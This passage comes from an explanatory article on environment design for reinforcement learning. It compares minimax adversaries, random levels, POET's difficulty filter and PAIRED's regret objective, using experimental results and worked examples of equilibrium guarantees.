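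| Test maze | Minimax | Random levels | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Labyrinth | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean of all eight mazes | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The minimax learners learned almost nothing that transferred, while the randomly trained learners could handle several of the mazes. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this difference, because the researchers chose the settings by the learner's return on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze. Removing the minimax adversary's recurrent network also left its performance unchanged.

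This does not strictly contradict the 2020 plateau, because the two experiments measured different things. Solved path length covers only the mazes a learner has solved, however few, whereas the 2021 scores count every failure. The order of placement may also have helped the later adversary, which could build a barrier and then put the start and the goal on opposite sides of it. If the adversary learned to do this early, the learner would have had little time to acquire even basic skills. This explanation is again an inference, and nobody has tested it by changing the order alone.

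*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports mean maze scores of 0.05 for minimax and 0.62 for random levels. It reuses the minimax learners from 2021 but tests them on a larger set of mazes. The random learners are new and trained on mazes with up to 60 walls, so the size of the gap partly reflects the different wall limits.

The researchers ran new minimax experiments in two other environments. One is a 7 by 7 grid in which touching lava ends the episode. They trained each learner for about 20 million steps and used two random generators. One generator draws the number of lava tiles, from 0 to 20, and then places them. The other samples lava separately for each placement, so the number of lava tiles clusters around an average. Each score is the mean of five runs.

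| Test level | Minimax | Random, separate placements | Random, number drawn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 10 lava tiles | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| 20 lava tiles | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.23 |

Here minimax training ends up close to domain randomisation, but only to its weaker form. The generator that draws the number of tiles first may have worked better because it gives the learner more levels with very little lava. The margins of error are wide (0.15 for the score of 0.33), so the experiment supports the general pattern more strongly than any single difference.

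The other environment is a two-legged walker that has to cross stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. Over ten runs, the minimax learners averaged −6.3 across six test courses, against 61.1 for learners trained on random terrain. On the easiest course, they scored 154 against 262, so they had mostly learned to walk on simple ground. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that learners facing too many hard courses stop trying to move forward and settle for avoiding the 100-point penalty for falling. This resembles the cautious policies that result from the minimax game when failed attempts are penalized.

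Some of the gap between minimax and random levels, however, may come from the difficulty of training any adversary by reinforcement learning rather than from the minimax objective. Such an adversary makes many choices before it gets a single reward. PAIRED's adversary, which earns nothing from impossible terrain, did about as badly as minimax on the walker, with an average of −2.9, and its scores in the lava grid were close to those of minimax. The 2021 mazes give a rough idea of how much of the gap this difficulty explains, since scores there fell from 0.4 with random levels to 0.2 with PAIRED and 0.0 with minimax.

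Beukman and colleagues avoided this difficulty by leaving out the learned adversary. They generated random levels, kept those where the learner's return was lowest, and trained the learner on them. About half of the generated levels were deliberately awkward. In one experiment these were small T-shaped mazes with an invisible goal, and in another they were ordinary mazes in which the learner could see nothing. In both experiments, the minimax learners solved fewer ordinary test mazes than learners trained with a method designed to move past such levels. They also did worse on four simulated robots. Low-scoring levels can therefore hold training back even without a learned adversary. But since the researchers built the awkward levels to expose a weakness of regret, the experiments are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary mazes.

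Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2023) present *minimax*, a fast library for such experiments that includes the minimax baseline, but they publish no scores for that baseline. The main evidence on learned minimax adversaries in these mazes is therefore still the 2020 runs and the ten runs from 2021.

### How strong are random levels?

The random baseline of 2020 was weaker than it could have been. Jiang and colleagues report that it used at most 25 walls, whereas the PAIRED adversary could place up to 50. When they gave both systems 50, random levels produced better learners than PAIRED. After about 500 million steps, the randomly trained learners solved nearly all the test mazes. With that many walls, random placement often produces corridors and corners, so the learner practices navigating them. The researchers used 25 walls in their main comparison because 50 made the task too easy to show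 differences between the methods.

This changes what "near domain randomisation" means in the 2020 result. The minimax learner's adversary could use 50 walls, and the learner levelled off near a random baseline that had half as many. With equal limits, the two might have differed. The gap in solved path length might have been small, because extra random walls lengthen the shortest routes only somewhat, but the transfer scores would probably have differed more.

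Later implementations have given conflicting results on whether random levels or PAIRED works better. The figures below are the fractions of test mazes solved, averaged over ten runs. The last two rows come from *JaxUED* (Coward, Beukman and Foerster, 2024), which reimplemented the main methods from scratch.

| Implementation | Random levels | PAIRED |
|---|---|---|
| Code from 2021 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
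| Library from 2023 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| JaxUED | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| JaxUED, at most 25 walls | 0.54 | 0.17 |

In the code from 2021 and in JaxUED with the normal number of walls, random levels lead PAIRED by less than one standard deviation of PAIRED's scores across runs. In the library from 2023, PAIRED leads by 0.08, more than either method's standard deviation (0.05 for random levels and 0.04 for PAIRED). The gap is largest in the setting with few walls, where a random generator should have the most trouble producing structure. Coward and colleagues call the strength of domain randomisation surprising and contrary to earlier findings. With the normal number of walls, methods that select levels by score reached between 0.66 and 0.72, hardly better than random levels.

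An implementation detail may explain part of the improvement. Some earlier code handled random levels as methods that replay stored levels do, switching to a new batch of mazes after a fixed number of steps and losing any episode still in progress. Coward and colleagues instead let each episode finish before starting the next one in a new maze, which is the usual practice in reinforcement learning. They did not test how much this change contributed.

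In results from 2026, learners trained on random levels were slightly further behind the best alternatives than in earlier results, but far above the 2020 baseline. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, they succeeded in 76% of attempts across eight test mazes, compared with 83% to 88% for three methods that choose levels by score. They solved Labyrinth in 51% of attempts, while the random learners of 2020 never solved it.

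## Does a population of agents and environments prevent the stall?

One proposed remedy is to train many agents in many environments at once, so that an agent that did well in one environment can replace an agent that is stuck in another. Two results on this idea seem to conflict. In the 2020 maze experiment, Dennis and colleagues also trained populations of minimax adversaries and learners, drawing one of each for every episode. Even in the best setting, with three adversaries and three learners, the solved path length stayed close to that of random training. But in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) had reported a population that kept producing harder obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, along with agents that could cross them.

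The two systems differ in both size and filtering. POET discards new courses that are too hard or too easy for its current agents, while Dennis and colleagues describe no such filter for their populations.

### Minimal criterion coevolution

Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley published a precursor to the filter in 2017, an algorithm called minimal criterion coevolution. As Wang and colleagues describe it, a population of mazes evolves alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. Mazes are not rewarded for difficulty, but within a single run they became more complex and the networks kept solving them.

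The rule for mazes excludes every unsolvable one. In the running example, it would admit Easy and Medium and reject both Hard and Impossible, since the learner never solves either. The rule is stricter than it needs to be, because if a mutation makes a solved maze slightly too hard for every current network, the algorithm deletes the maze even if a little practice would have been enough to solve it. Complexity can therefore grow only by drift, when random changes produce a more complex maze that some network can already solve. The algorithm also does no further training on a maze once a network has solved it.

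### How POET works

POET keeps a population of pairs, each with one obstacle course and one agent that trains on it. The agent controls four joints and senses the terrain ahead with ten distance readings. It earns reward for moving forward and loses a little for tilting and for effort. If it falls, it loses 100 points and the episode ends. A course counts as solved when the agent reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

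A few numbers describe each course: the ranges of stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. A run begins with one flat course and an untrained agent, and then repeats these operations:

1. Any course whose agent scores at least 200 may reproduce. POET makes up to 512 altered copies, changing the numbers in small increments, such as 0.2 for stump height and 0.4 for gap width. Each new course starts with a copy of its parent's agent.
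2. POET tests that agent on the new course and discards the course if the score is below 50 or above 300.
3. It ranks the remaining courses by novelty, which is the average distance between a course's numbers and those of the five most similar courses, past or present.
4. Starting with the most novel course, it tries out every agent in the population, keeps the best one for that course, and checks the range from 50 to 300 again. It admits a limited number of courses this way. When the population is full, the oldest pairs leave.
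5. Every agent trains on its own course.
6. At intervals, POET tries all the other agents on each course, both as they are and after one training step there. If one of them beats the current agent, a copy of it takes over.

The second check in step 4 mainly catches courses that are too easy, because the parent's agent has already scored at least 50 and the best agent in the population should do no worse. POET therefore admits a new course only if the parent's agent makes some progress on it and no agent does extremely well. The upper limit is above the success mark of 230, so POET can admit a course that an agent already solves, provided the agent doesn't solve it very efficiently.

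In step 5, POET trains the agent with evolution strategies, a method that scores 512 slightly altered copies of the agent's weights and moves the weights towards the alterations that did best. If all the copies earn the same return, the alterations cancel out on average, so the method needs varied returns, as policy gradients do. The lower limit of 50 makes a course more likely to provide them.

### Evidence from the walker

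Wang and colleagues first tested whether POET's courses were hard by taking three that POET had created and solved, and training new agents directly on each one with the same optimiser. They made five attempts per course, each with up to 16,000 training steps. The best scores were 17.9 on wide gaps, 39.6 on rough ground and 13.6 on high stumps, far below 230. The agents had learned to walk up to the first difficult obstacle and stand still, which avoids the penalty for falling. All three scores are also below 50, so POET would not have introduced these courses based on these agents' performance.

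The researchers chose the courses from those POET had solved, so the comparison doesn't show that POET could solve a hard course picked in advance. They say that POET cannot guarantee reaching a particular target.

A stronger control was a direct curriculum that began with flat ground and made the obstacles harder at random, by the same increments as POET, until they matched the target course. The agent moved to the next course whenever it scored 200. Wang and colleagues sorted the targets by three conditions: a maximum stump height of at least 2.4, a maximum gap width of at least 6, and a roughness of at least 4.5. Courses that met one condition counted as challenging, two as very challenging, and three as extremely challenging. The direct curriculum often solved the challenging courses but failed on the harder ones, whereas POET had solved courses of all three kinds in each of its three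 runs.

This suggests that one gradual path is not enough, but the comparison has two weaknesses as a test of the population. First, the control never checked whether the next course was too hard for the agent. After an unlucky increase in difficulty, the agent had to keep training on that course, whereas POET could have discarded it and tried another. Second, the control received only as much training as POET used on the target's direct line of ancestors, including transfers. That amount excluded training on POET's other branches, some of which may have failed.

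The best evidence that the population helps comes from three further runs in which POET kept its filter and its many pairs but never moved agents to other courses. Agents in these runs solved no extremely challenging courses, and the courses they solved covered significantly less of the range of possible obstacles.

Transfer can help an agent escape a poor habit. In one case, an agent on flat ground had learned to move forward in a crouch. POET copied it to a new course with small stumps, where crouching made it stumble, and after several hundred rounds of training the copy learned to stand up and jump. POET then transferred the copy back to the flat course, where it went on to reach a score of 349. When the researchers trained the crouching agent for 3,000 rounds without transfer, it reached 309 and still crouched. The flat course was solvable all along and the agent was getting plenty of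 reward there, so this was a different problem from an adversary that supplies impossible levels.

### Is it the filter or the population?

Dennis and colleagues call POET a population of minimax adversaries and describe their own population baseline as their closest approximation of it. They considered a direct comparison difficult because many parts of POET are specific to the walker. They thought POET differed from ordinary minimax training mainly because it kept populations and periodically swapped their members.

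POET creates new courses by random mutation, not with a trained adversary that earns reward when an agent fails. According to the main text of the POET paper, when too many new courses pass the check, those with the lowest scores enter first, which resembles the minimax objective. According to the paper's supplement, POET ranks them by novelty instead. Even under the main text's rule, an agent must have scored at least 50 on a course before it can enter, so the rule cannot favour courses where every agent fails.

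Adding more adversaries does not provide this protection. Suppose three learners solve Medium with success rates of 0.6, 0.3 and 0. An adversary that meets them equally often has an average payoff of −0.3 on Medium and 0 on Impossible. The average success rate cannot be below zero, so no level gives an adversary a higher payoff than Impossible, however many learners there are. Three adversaries with the same reward therefore all have the same incentive to build it. Swapping learners doesn't help once they do, because all learners score the same on an impossible maze, so the scores give no basis for choosing between them.

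Lanier and colleagues come closest to testing the two ingredients separately. They trained a plain minimax adversary and a penalised one with the same population method, so only the adversary's payoff differed. Since the plain version failed and the penalty corrected this, a population is not enough when the adversary can choose impossible levels. But they kept the threshold fixed throughout training and measured worst-case scores on feasible levels, so the experiment doesn't show whether a filter makes difficulty keep rising.

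A filter for solvability alone may not be enough. Dharna, Togelius and Soros (2020), in *Co-generation of game levels and game-playing agents*, adapted POET to two simple video games. In one, based on *Zelda*, the agent takes a key to a door while avoiding or killing monsters, and in a harder version it must reach several doors. In the other, *Solar Fox*, it collects coins under fire. Their system, PINSKY, kept POET's population and transfers but filtered levels using players from outside the population. A level was too easy if an agent making random moves could win, and too hard if a search program that plans ahead for 40 milliseconds per move could not win.

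| Game | Admitted levels | Share solved by PINSKY's agents |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Fox | 448 | 85% |
| Zelda, one door | 684 | 65% |
| Zelda, several doors | 1,353 | 13% |
| Zelda, several doors, reward tied to winning | 1,344 | 29% |

The search program had beaten every one of these levels, so they were all solvable. In the running example, the filter removed Impossible but could keep Hard. Dharna and colleagues report that levels of suitable difficulty became rarer over time. Mutations added complexity more often than they removed it, and the oldest and simplest levels left the population first. In some of the remaining levels, the agent started right beside a monster and survived only if it immediately turned and attacked.

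The reward explains part of the failure. In the original *Zelda* scoring, an agent could earn more by killing monsters than by winning, and a reward for winning quickly more than doubled the share of multi-door levels solved. Rewards are also much rarer in these games than on the walker's courses, and each row of the table is a single run. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the filter's effect, but it shows that most levels can remain unsolved even with a population, transfers and a guarantee of solvability.

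These results make the filter the more likely explanation for the difference between POET and the maze populations. The filter directly addresses the cause of the minimax stall by allowing only new levels on which a current agent makes some progress. The population, and transfer in particular, then appears to let training go further. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dennis and colleagues tested this directly by running POET without its filter or adding one to the maze populations.

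### What the method costs

Someone has to choose the thresholds by hand. The values 50, 200, 230 and 300 suit the walker because its score rises gradually as it moves forward. A maze that rewards the agent only at the goal gives no partial score, so a similar filter would have to use a range of success rates, which would take many attempts per maze to measure.

Dennis and colleagues also object that POET wastes computation by generating many environments, testing agents in them and discarding most of them. The transfers also take a lot of computation. With 20 courses, a full round tries 19 outside agents on each course and gives each one a training step of 512 episodes there. That makes about 195,000 episodes, as many as 19 ordinary rounds of training. Each of the three main runs took about 10 days on 256 processor cores, or about 61,000 core-hours, which helps explain why there were so few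 runs.

POET produces a collection of specialists, each scored on the course it trained on. Dennis and colleagues note that the POET work did not test agents in unfamiliar environments. A population can therefore keep solving harder courses even if none of its agents copes well with new ones. ACCEL, a later method that also mutates levels, instead trains a single general learner.

### POET's own plateau

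POET also stalled eventually, for a different reason. Its courses consisted of a few kinds of regularly shaped obstacles, and it gradually ran out of new combinations. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) measured progress by counting the new environments that a run created and its agents later solved, leaving out any that were too hard or too easy when tested against all the agents produced so far. For the original system, this count levelled off after about 20,000 rounds.

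The enhanced version generates terrain with a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and returns the height of the ground. The network starts simple and mutations add parts to it, so the terrain can become more complex without a fixed list of obstacles. This terrain has no stump heights or gap widths to compare, so the enhanced version also needed a new measure of novelty.

The new measure compares courses by how the agents rank on them. All current and past agents try each course, and very low and very high scores are capped at fixed limits because they carry little information about learning. The scores are then converted to ranks, and two courses are far apart if their rankings differ. For example, an agent that walks with one leg raised may come last on flat ground, where this wastes energy, but first on a course with high stumps. The measure works for any kind of environment,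 but on the old courses it took 82% more computation than the hand-made measure to reach the same variety and difficulty.

In the original system, about half of the attempted transfers replaced the current agent, many of them probably because of a lucky score. The new rule required the newcomer to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, both before and after a trial training step. The replacement rate fell to 22%, and the system reached the same difficulty with about 80% as much computation as the original.

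With all these changes, the count of new solved environments kept rising almost steadily for 60,000 rounds, though a little more slowly after 30,000. Wang and colleagues attribute the slowdown to harder courses that take longer to learn. They expect the count to level off eventually, because the walker can physically cross only a limited number of obstacle courses. Since the count doesn't measure difficulty, its rise alone doesn't prove that the environments are getting harder.

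The researchers again tried to solve POET's courses by other means. They picked 15 courses from the early, middle and late stages of five runs, and trained agents on them either directly or through a curriculum that gradually changed flat ground into the target course. Both methods could solve early courses but did significantly worse than POET on the middle and late ones. This held for evolution strategies and for PPO, the algorithm from the maze experiments, so POET's advantage doesn't come from comparing it with one weak optimiser. Each run of the enhanced system took about 12 days on 750 cores, or 216,000 core-hours, more than three times as much as a run of the original.

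### Later systems

Many later systems still matched tasks to the agents' ability, and some also kept the population. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), a population of agents trains on tasks that the system generates as they learn. The system adjusts the distribution of these tasks to improve the population's results on a validation set separate from the training tasks.

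*Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), a survey of systems that develop a robot's body together with its controller, describes two extensions of POET. One lets the body evolve too, so the walker is no longer limited to the gaps that the original's fixed legs could cross. The other, LLM-POET, replaces POET's mutations with a language model that writes new environments for a population of soft robots, and these environments become harder as the robots improve.

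In 2026, surveys of language-model agents treated adjusting difficulty as a general principle. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes generators that place new tasks near the limit of what the agent can currently do. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise recommends environments that adapt their difficulty and rules to the agent's current abilities.

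Filtering doesn't require a population. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a car that must avoid hitting the one in front, where bad weather can limit its acceleration so much that a crash is unavoidable. Training only on such cases would keep the policy from learning to handle good weather. The method therefore trains a single policy while working out which conditions are survivable, and looks for the largest set of conditions in which that policy can stay safe.

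## How does rewarding regret change which environments the adversary builds?

POET filters out impossible levels by testing each new level against thresholds that someone has to choose. PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design), a system by Dennis and colleagues, instead uses regret as the adversary's reward, so the adversary gets no reward for an impossible level. However, the reward still has no term for the learner's progress, and the level with the most regret can be one that gives the learner no gradient.

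### How PAIRED estimates regret

In PAIRED, a second agent, the antagonist, stands in for the best policy on each level. It has the same kind of network as the learner, also starts untrained, and gets no extra information. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a level.
2. The learner and the antagonist each play several episodes on it.
3. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's best return minus the learner's average return.
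4. All three networks update. The adversary and the antagonist move towards a larger difference, and the learner towards a smaller one.

If each agent plays M episodes, with returns A₁ to A_M for the antagonist and L₁ to L_M for the learner, the estimate is

Regret ≈ max(A₁, …, A_M) − (L₁ + … + L_M) / M

On a given level, the learner can reduce regret only by raising its own return, so the same behaviour minimises regret and maximises the ordinary reward. The choice between them can still matter in practice, because the other agent's luck adds noise to the regret. In Dennis and colleagues' maze experiments, solved paths were longer when both agents trained on the ordinary reward, but the transfer results came from agents trained on regret.

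They use the antagonist's best episode because they found that this reduces noise and rewards solvable levels more accurately. For example, an antagonist that solves a level 60% of the time has an average return of 0.6, but its expected best return over four attempts is 1 − 0.4⁴, or about 0.97, which is much closer to the maximum score of 1.

The best-minus-average formula also gives a positive payoff when the antagonist is no better than the learner. If both solve a level with probability p and each plays twice, the expected payoff is

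1 − (1 − p)² − p = p(1 − p)

Part of PAIRED's reward is zero for levels that the agents always or never solve and highest for levels they solve half the time. With four attempts each, the peak moves to a success rate of about 0.37. This part of the reward therefore favours levels with mixed results, whatever the difference in skill between the two agents.

### The four levels under regret

In the running example, suppose the antagonist is slightly better than the learner, with success rates of 0.95 on Easy, 0.6 on Medium and 0 on the other two. To keep the arithmetic simple, the last column uses the difference between the agents' expected returns instead of the antagonist's best episode.

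| Level | Learner | Antagonist | Minimax payoff | True regret | Difference between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.95 | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that knew the true regret would avoid Impossible, which is unsolvable, and build Hard. Hard is solvable but much too hard for the learner, which would still fail every attempt and get no gradient, so training could stall just as it does under minimax.

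PAIRED's adversary builds Medium because the antagonist can't solve Hard either. The regret estimate for Hard is therefore too low, but here the error helps the learner by keeping the adversary to levels that an agent in training can already solve. Hard and Impossible still give the adversary equal payoffs, as they did under minimax, but these are now its lowest payoffs instead of its highest.

Suppose that both agents now practise on Medium, and that some of what they learn carries over to Hard, a little more of it for the antagonist:

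| Level | Learner | Antagonist | Difference between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Medium | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Hard | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Medium now has almost no value for the adversary, and Hard has become its best choice. The learner now solves Hard once in 50 attempts, so its gradient there is no longer zero. The growing path lengths in PAIRED's mazes are consistent with many such shifts to harder environments.

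The move depends on the antagonist outperforming the protagonist on Hard. If both agents still failed there, all four payoffs would be close to zero and the adversary would have almost nothing to learn from. Jiang and colleagues point out that the adversary also lags behind changes in the agents because it adapts only through gradient updates.

### Does regret reward the learner's improvement?

It does not, and comparing the two payoffs shows this exactly:

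Minimax: −U(π, θ)

Regret: U(π\*, θ) − U(π, θ)

The extra term in regret, U(π\*, θ), depends on the level but not on the learner's current policy, so when the learner improves on a level, the regret and minimax adversaries lose the same amount of reward there. Regret therefore gives the adversary no more reward than minimax does for building levels that the learner improves on.

The extra term changes how the adversary compares levels. Under minimax, the highest payoff in the running example is 0, so an adversary that loses payoff on Medium moves to Impossible. True regret makes 0 the lowest payoff, and every solvable level that the learner hasn't mastered gives more. As the learner improves, the adversary therefore moves from one solvable level to another, and its search for the learner's remaining weaknesses produces a curriculum as a by-product.

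An adversary that maximised regret over all of training would have an incentive to prevent learning, because a learner that stays weak keeps producing regret. PAIRED avoids this because each level is a separate episode for the adversary, so later payoffs don't affect its choice. High regret also doesn't guarantee that the learner can improve. Beukman and colleagues give cases in which the learner already plays as well as its limited view allows and still has high regret.

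For contrast, Li, Tio and Varakantham (2026), in *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*, describe a teacher that does earn reward for progress. Their system, SHED, keeps a fixed set of m evaluation levels that the learner never trains on. The teacher sees the learner's scores on them, builds a training level, lets the learner practise for a fixed number of steps and then tests it again. If the scores change from pᵢ to pᵢ′, the teacher's reward is

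Σ (pᵢ′ − pᵢ) − η · cv

where cv measures how unevenly the changes are spread over the evaluation levels and η sets the weight of this penalty. If an evaluation level resembles Medium, a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 adds 0.2 to this teacher's reward, whereas it costs a minimax or regret adversary 0.2 on Medium. The teacher also maximises its total reward over a limited budget of levels, so it can gain by building a level that only pays off later.

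This reward is slow to measure. PAIRED can score a level after a few episodes, but each step of SHED's teacher requires a stretch of training and a new round of tests. To reduce the training and testing needed, Li and colleagues train a generative model to predict how the learner's scores will change and use its predictions as additional experience for the teacher. They report that SHED outperformed several other methods, including PAIRED, when the number of training levels was limited. Since SHED also gives its teacher far more information about the learner, the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from rewarding progress.

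### The easiest task the learner still fails

Regret can also influence the order in which the adversary builds levels. Dennis and colleagues argue that rewarding regret favours the easiest task on which the learner fails and the antagonist succeeds, provided that faster solutions earn more reward. Their maze reward meets this condition, since reaching the goal at step M of at most T earns 1 − 0.9 · M/T.

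Take two mazes that the learner never solves, with T = 250. The antagonist solves one in 10 steps and the other in 100:

10 steps: 1 − 0.9 · 10/250 = 0.964

100 steps: 1 − 0.9 · 100/250 = 0.64

The learner's return is 0 in both mazes, so these are also the regrets, and an adversary rewarded for regret gets more from building the shorter maze. A minimax adversary gets 0 from either, so it has no reason to prefer one. Once the learner starts solving the short maze, the regret there falls. If the learner succeeds 34% of the time and is as fast as the antagonist when it does, the regret is about 0.964 · 0.66 = 0.64, the same as for the long maze. Above that success rate, the long maze has the higher regret, so an adversary rewarded for regret would switch to it well before the learner had mastered the short one.

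Gur and colleagues make the same argument for websites, where a small penalty at each step rewards efficiency, and *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* repeats it for regret objectives in general. But without a speed bonus, every maze that the antagonist always solves and the learner never solves gives the same regret of 1, so the adversary has no incentive to build the easier ones. "Easiest" also means quickest for an agent that already knows what to do. A goal ten steps away behind an unusual arrangement of walls may be much harder to learn to reach than one at the end of a long corridor, yet the adversary gets a higher reward for the nearer goal.

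The idea is older than PAIRED. Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play*, trained two policies, called Alice and Bob, that control the same agent in turn. Alice acts for a while and stops. Bob must then either undo what Alice did or, after a reset, repeat it. If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are proportional to

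Alice: max(0, t_B − t_A)

Bob: −t_B

When Bob fails, t_B is the number of steps Alice left unused. With a limit of 80 steps, a task that Bob fails gives Alice 70 − 10 = 60 if she did it in 10 steps, but only 50 − 30 = 20 if she took 30. A task that Alice does in 10 steps and Bob in 12 gives her 2. Alice therefore does best with the simplest tasks that Bob can't complete. The tasks are solvable because Alice has just done them or, in the undoing version, because the method is restricted to environments where actions are at least nearly reversible.

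In a corridor of 25 positions, Alice set easy tasks first and harder ones later. Bob learned about as well as an agent with a bonus for visiting new places. When Alice moved at random instead, this helped Bob at the start but later held Bob back, because Bob never practised long journeys. Alice can only set tasks within an existing environment, whereas PAIRED's adversary builds new environments.

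*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports less success with this method, because Alice often got stuck. Once Bob could return quickly from the positions Alice had been choosing, Alice's reward there dropped to 0. Many of Alice's other actions also gave 0, so Alice had no signal to guide it towards harder positions. As the learner improves, the adversary loses its incentive to stay with the same level, but it still has to find another level that gives it a reward.

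### What an equilibrium guarantees

Two theorems from Dennis and colleagues describe what PAIRED would produce if the learner, the antagonist and the adversary all found optimal strategies. The first assumes that the three networks are at a Nash equilibrium and that the antagonist and the adversary coordinate, meaning that these two could not earn more even by changing their strategies together. The learner's policy is then a minimax regret policy.

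To see why, treat the antagonist and the adversary as one opponent that picks a level and a policy to play on it. Call the opponent's equilibrium choice a, and let V(π, a) be the difference in return when the learner uses policy π. Write π₀ for the learner's equilibrium policy. Then for every other policy π

largest regret of π₀ = V(π₀, a) ≤ V(π, a) ≤ largest regret of π

The equality holds because the opponent has chosen the level and rival policy that give the largest difference, which is by definition the largest regret. The first inequality holds because the learner can't reduce the difference by switching to π. The second holds because no choice by the opponent can produce a difference greater than π's largest regret. So no policy's largest regret is smaller than π₀'s.

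Without the assumption that the adversary and antagonist coordinate, training could stall completely at a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the adversary builds Impossible and both agents have learned nothing and fail on every level. Neither agent can raise its return on Impossible, and the adversary gets 0 from any other level too, so no one gains by changing strategy alone. Coordination rules out this equilibrium because the adversary could switch to Easy at the same time as the antagonist switched to a policy that solves it, and together they would earn 1.

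Without coordination, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the learner does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. The learner could always copy the antagonist, which would make the difference between the antagonist's score and its own zero, so at equilibrium that difference is at most zero. It can't be positive on any other level either, because the adversary would build that level instead. As Gur and colleagues note, the learner then only has to become as good as the antagonist, which guarantees little if the antagonist is poor.

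### When does minimax regret guarantee success?

The other theorem, stated earlier, is that under certain conditions a minimax regret policy succeeds wherever success is possible. If successful outcomes score between S_min and S_max and failures between F_min and F_max, the proof requires S_min − F_max to be larger than both S_max − S_min and F_max − F_min.

The theorem assumes that a single policy succeeds on every solvable level. Its regret on such a level is at most S_max − S_min, because it scores at least S_min and no policy can score above S_max. On an unsolvable level, its regret is at most F_max − F_min. Both bounds are smaller than the gap, S_min − F_max, so its largest regret is too. A minimax regret policy's largest regret can't be higher than this policy's, so it is also smaller than the gap. But a policy that fails on a solvable level has a regret of at least S_min − F_max there.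 A minimax regret policy therefore can't fail on any solvable level.

The table sets out the earlier example of five levels, in which a score of 75 or more counts as success.

| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 25 |
| B | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
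| D | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| E | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 80 | 100 |
| F | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 100 |

Policy A can't rank first under any fixed weighting of the levels. On each level, the scores of policies B to F average 80, so under any such weighting at least one of them has a mean of 80 or more, above A's 75.

The example works only if the learner must commit to one of the six policies. If it can choose one of B to F at random at the start of each episode, its expected score is 80 on every level and its largest expected regret is 20, which is lower than A's 25. At equilibrium, the learner plays this mixture against an adversary that picks each level a fifth of the time. The mixture fails in one episode out of five, but minimax regret selects it over A, which never fails. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because mixing can produce expected scores,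 such as 50, that are neither successes nor failures. The problem disappears if one policy gets the best possible score on every level, since a minimax regret policy must then have zero regret everywhere.

The maze reward doesn't meet the theorem's conditions either. Scores for success range from 0.1 to almost 1, a spread of nearly 0.9, but the slowest success scores only 0.1 more than a failure. Suppose one learner solves every maze but takes 150 steps on a maze that can be solved in 10. Its regret there is 0.964 − 0.46 = 0.504. Another learner solves that maze directly but gives up on a maze whose shortest route takes 200 steps, where its regret is 0.28. If these are their largest regrets, the learner that gives up ranks higher under minimax regret.

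A smaller speed bonus would fix this. With a reward of 1 − c · M/T, the scores of successes differ by less than c and the gap between failure and the lowest success is 1 − c, so any c up to one half satisfies the condition on scores. But a smaller bonus also weakens the preference for easy tasks. At c = 0.4, the 10-step and 100-step mazes give regrets of 0.984 and 0.84, a difference of 0.144 instead of 0.324. A designer can have both the guarantee and a preference for easy tasks, but making the preference too strong loses the guarantee.

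### Rare levels and wrong goals

Training rarely finds an exact optimum, so it matters what an approximate one guarantees. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define an approximate minimax regret policy as one whose largest expected regret is within ε of the smallest possible. They study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In their example, a simulated mouse trains in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner and learns to go to the corner.

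If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in a fraction α of the training levels, a policy that always goes to the corner loses at most α in average return. Under domain randomisation, this policy counts as approximately optimal when α is no larger than ε. A regret adversary would instead keep building the rare mazes with the cheese outside the corner, because the corner policy fails on them and a better policy wouldn't. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an approximate minimax regret policy is within ε of the best average return under every distribution over the levels. This form of the theorem assumes that the policy observes the whole level; otherwise, the bound must also allow for regret that no policy can avoid.

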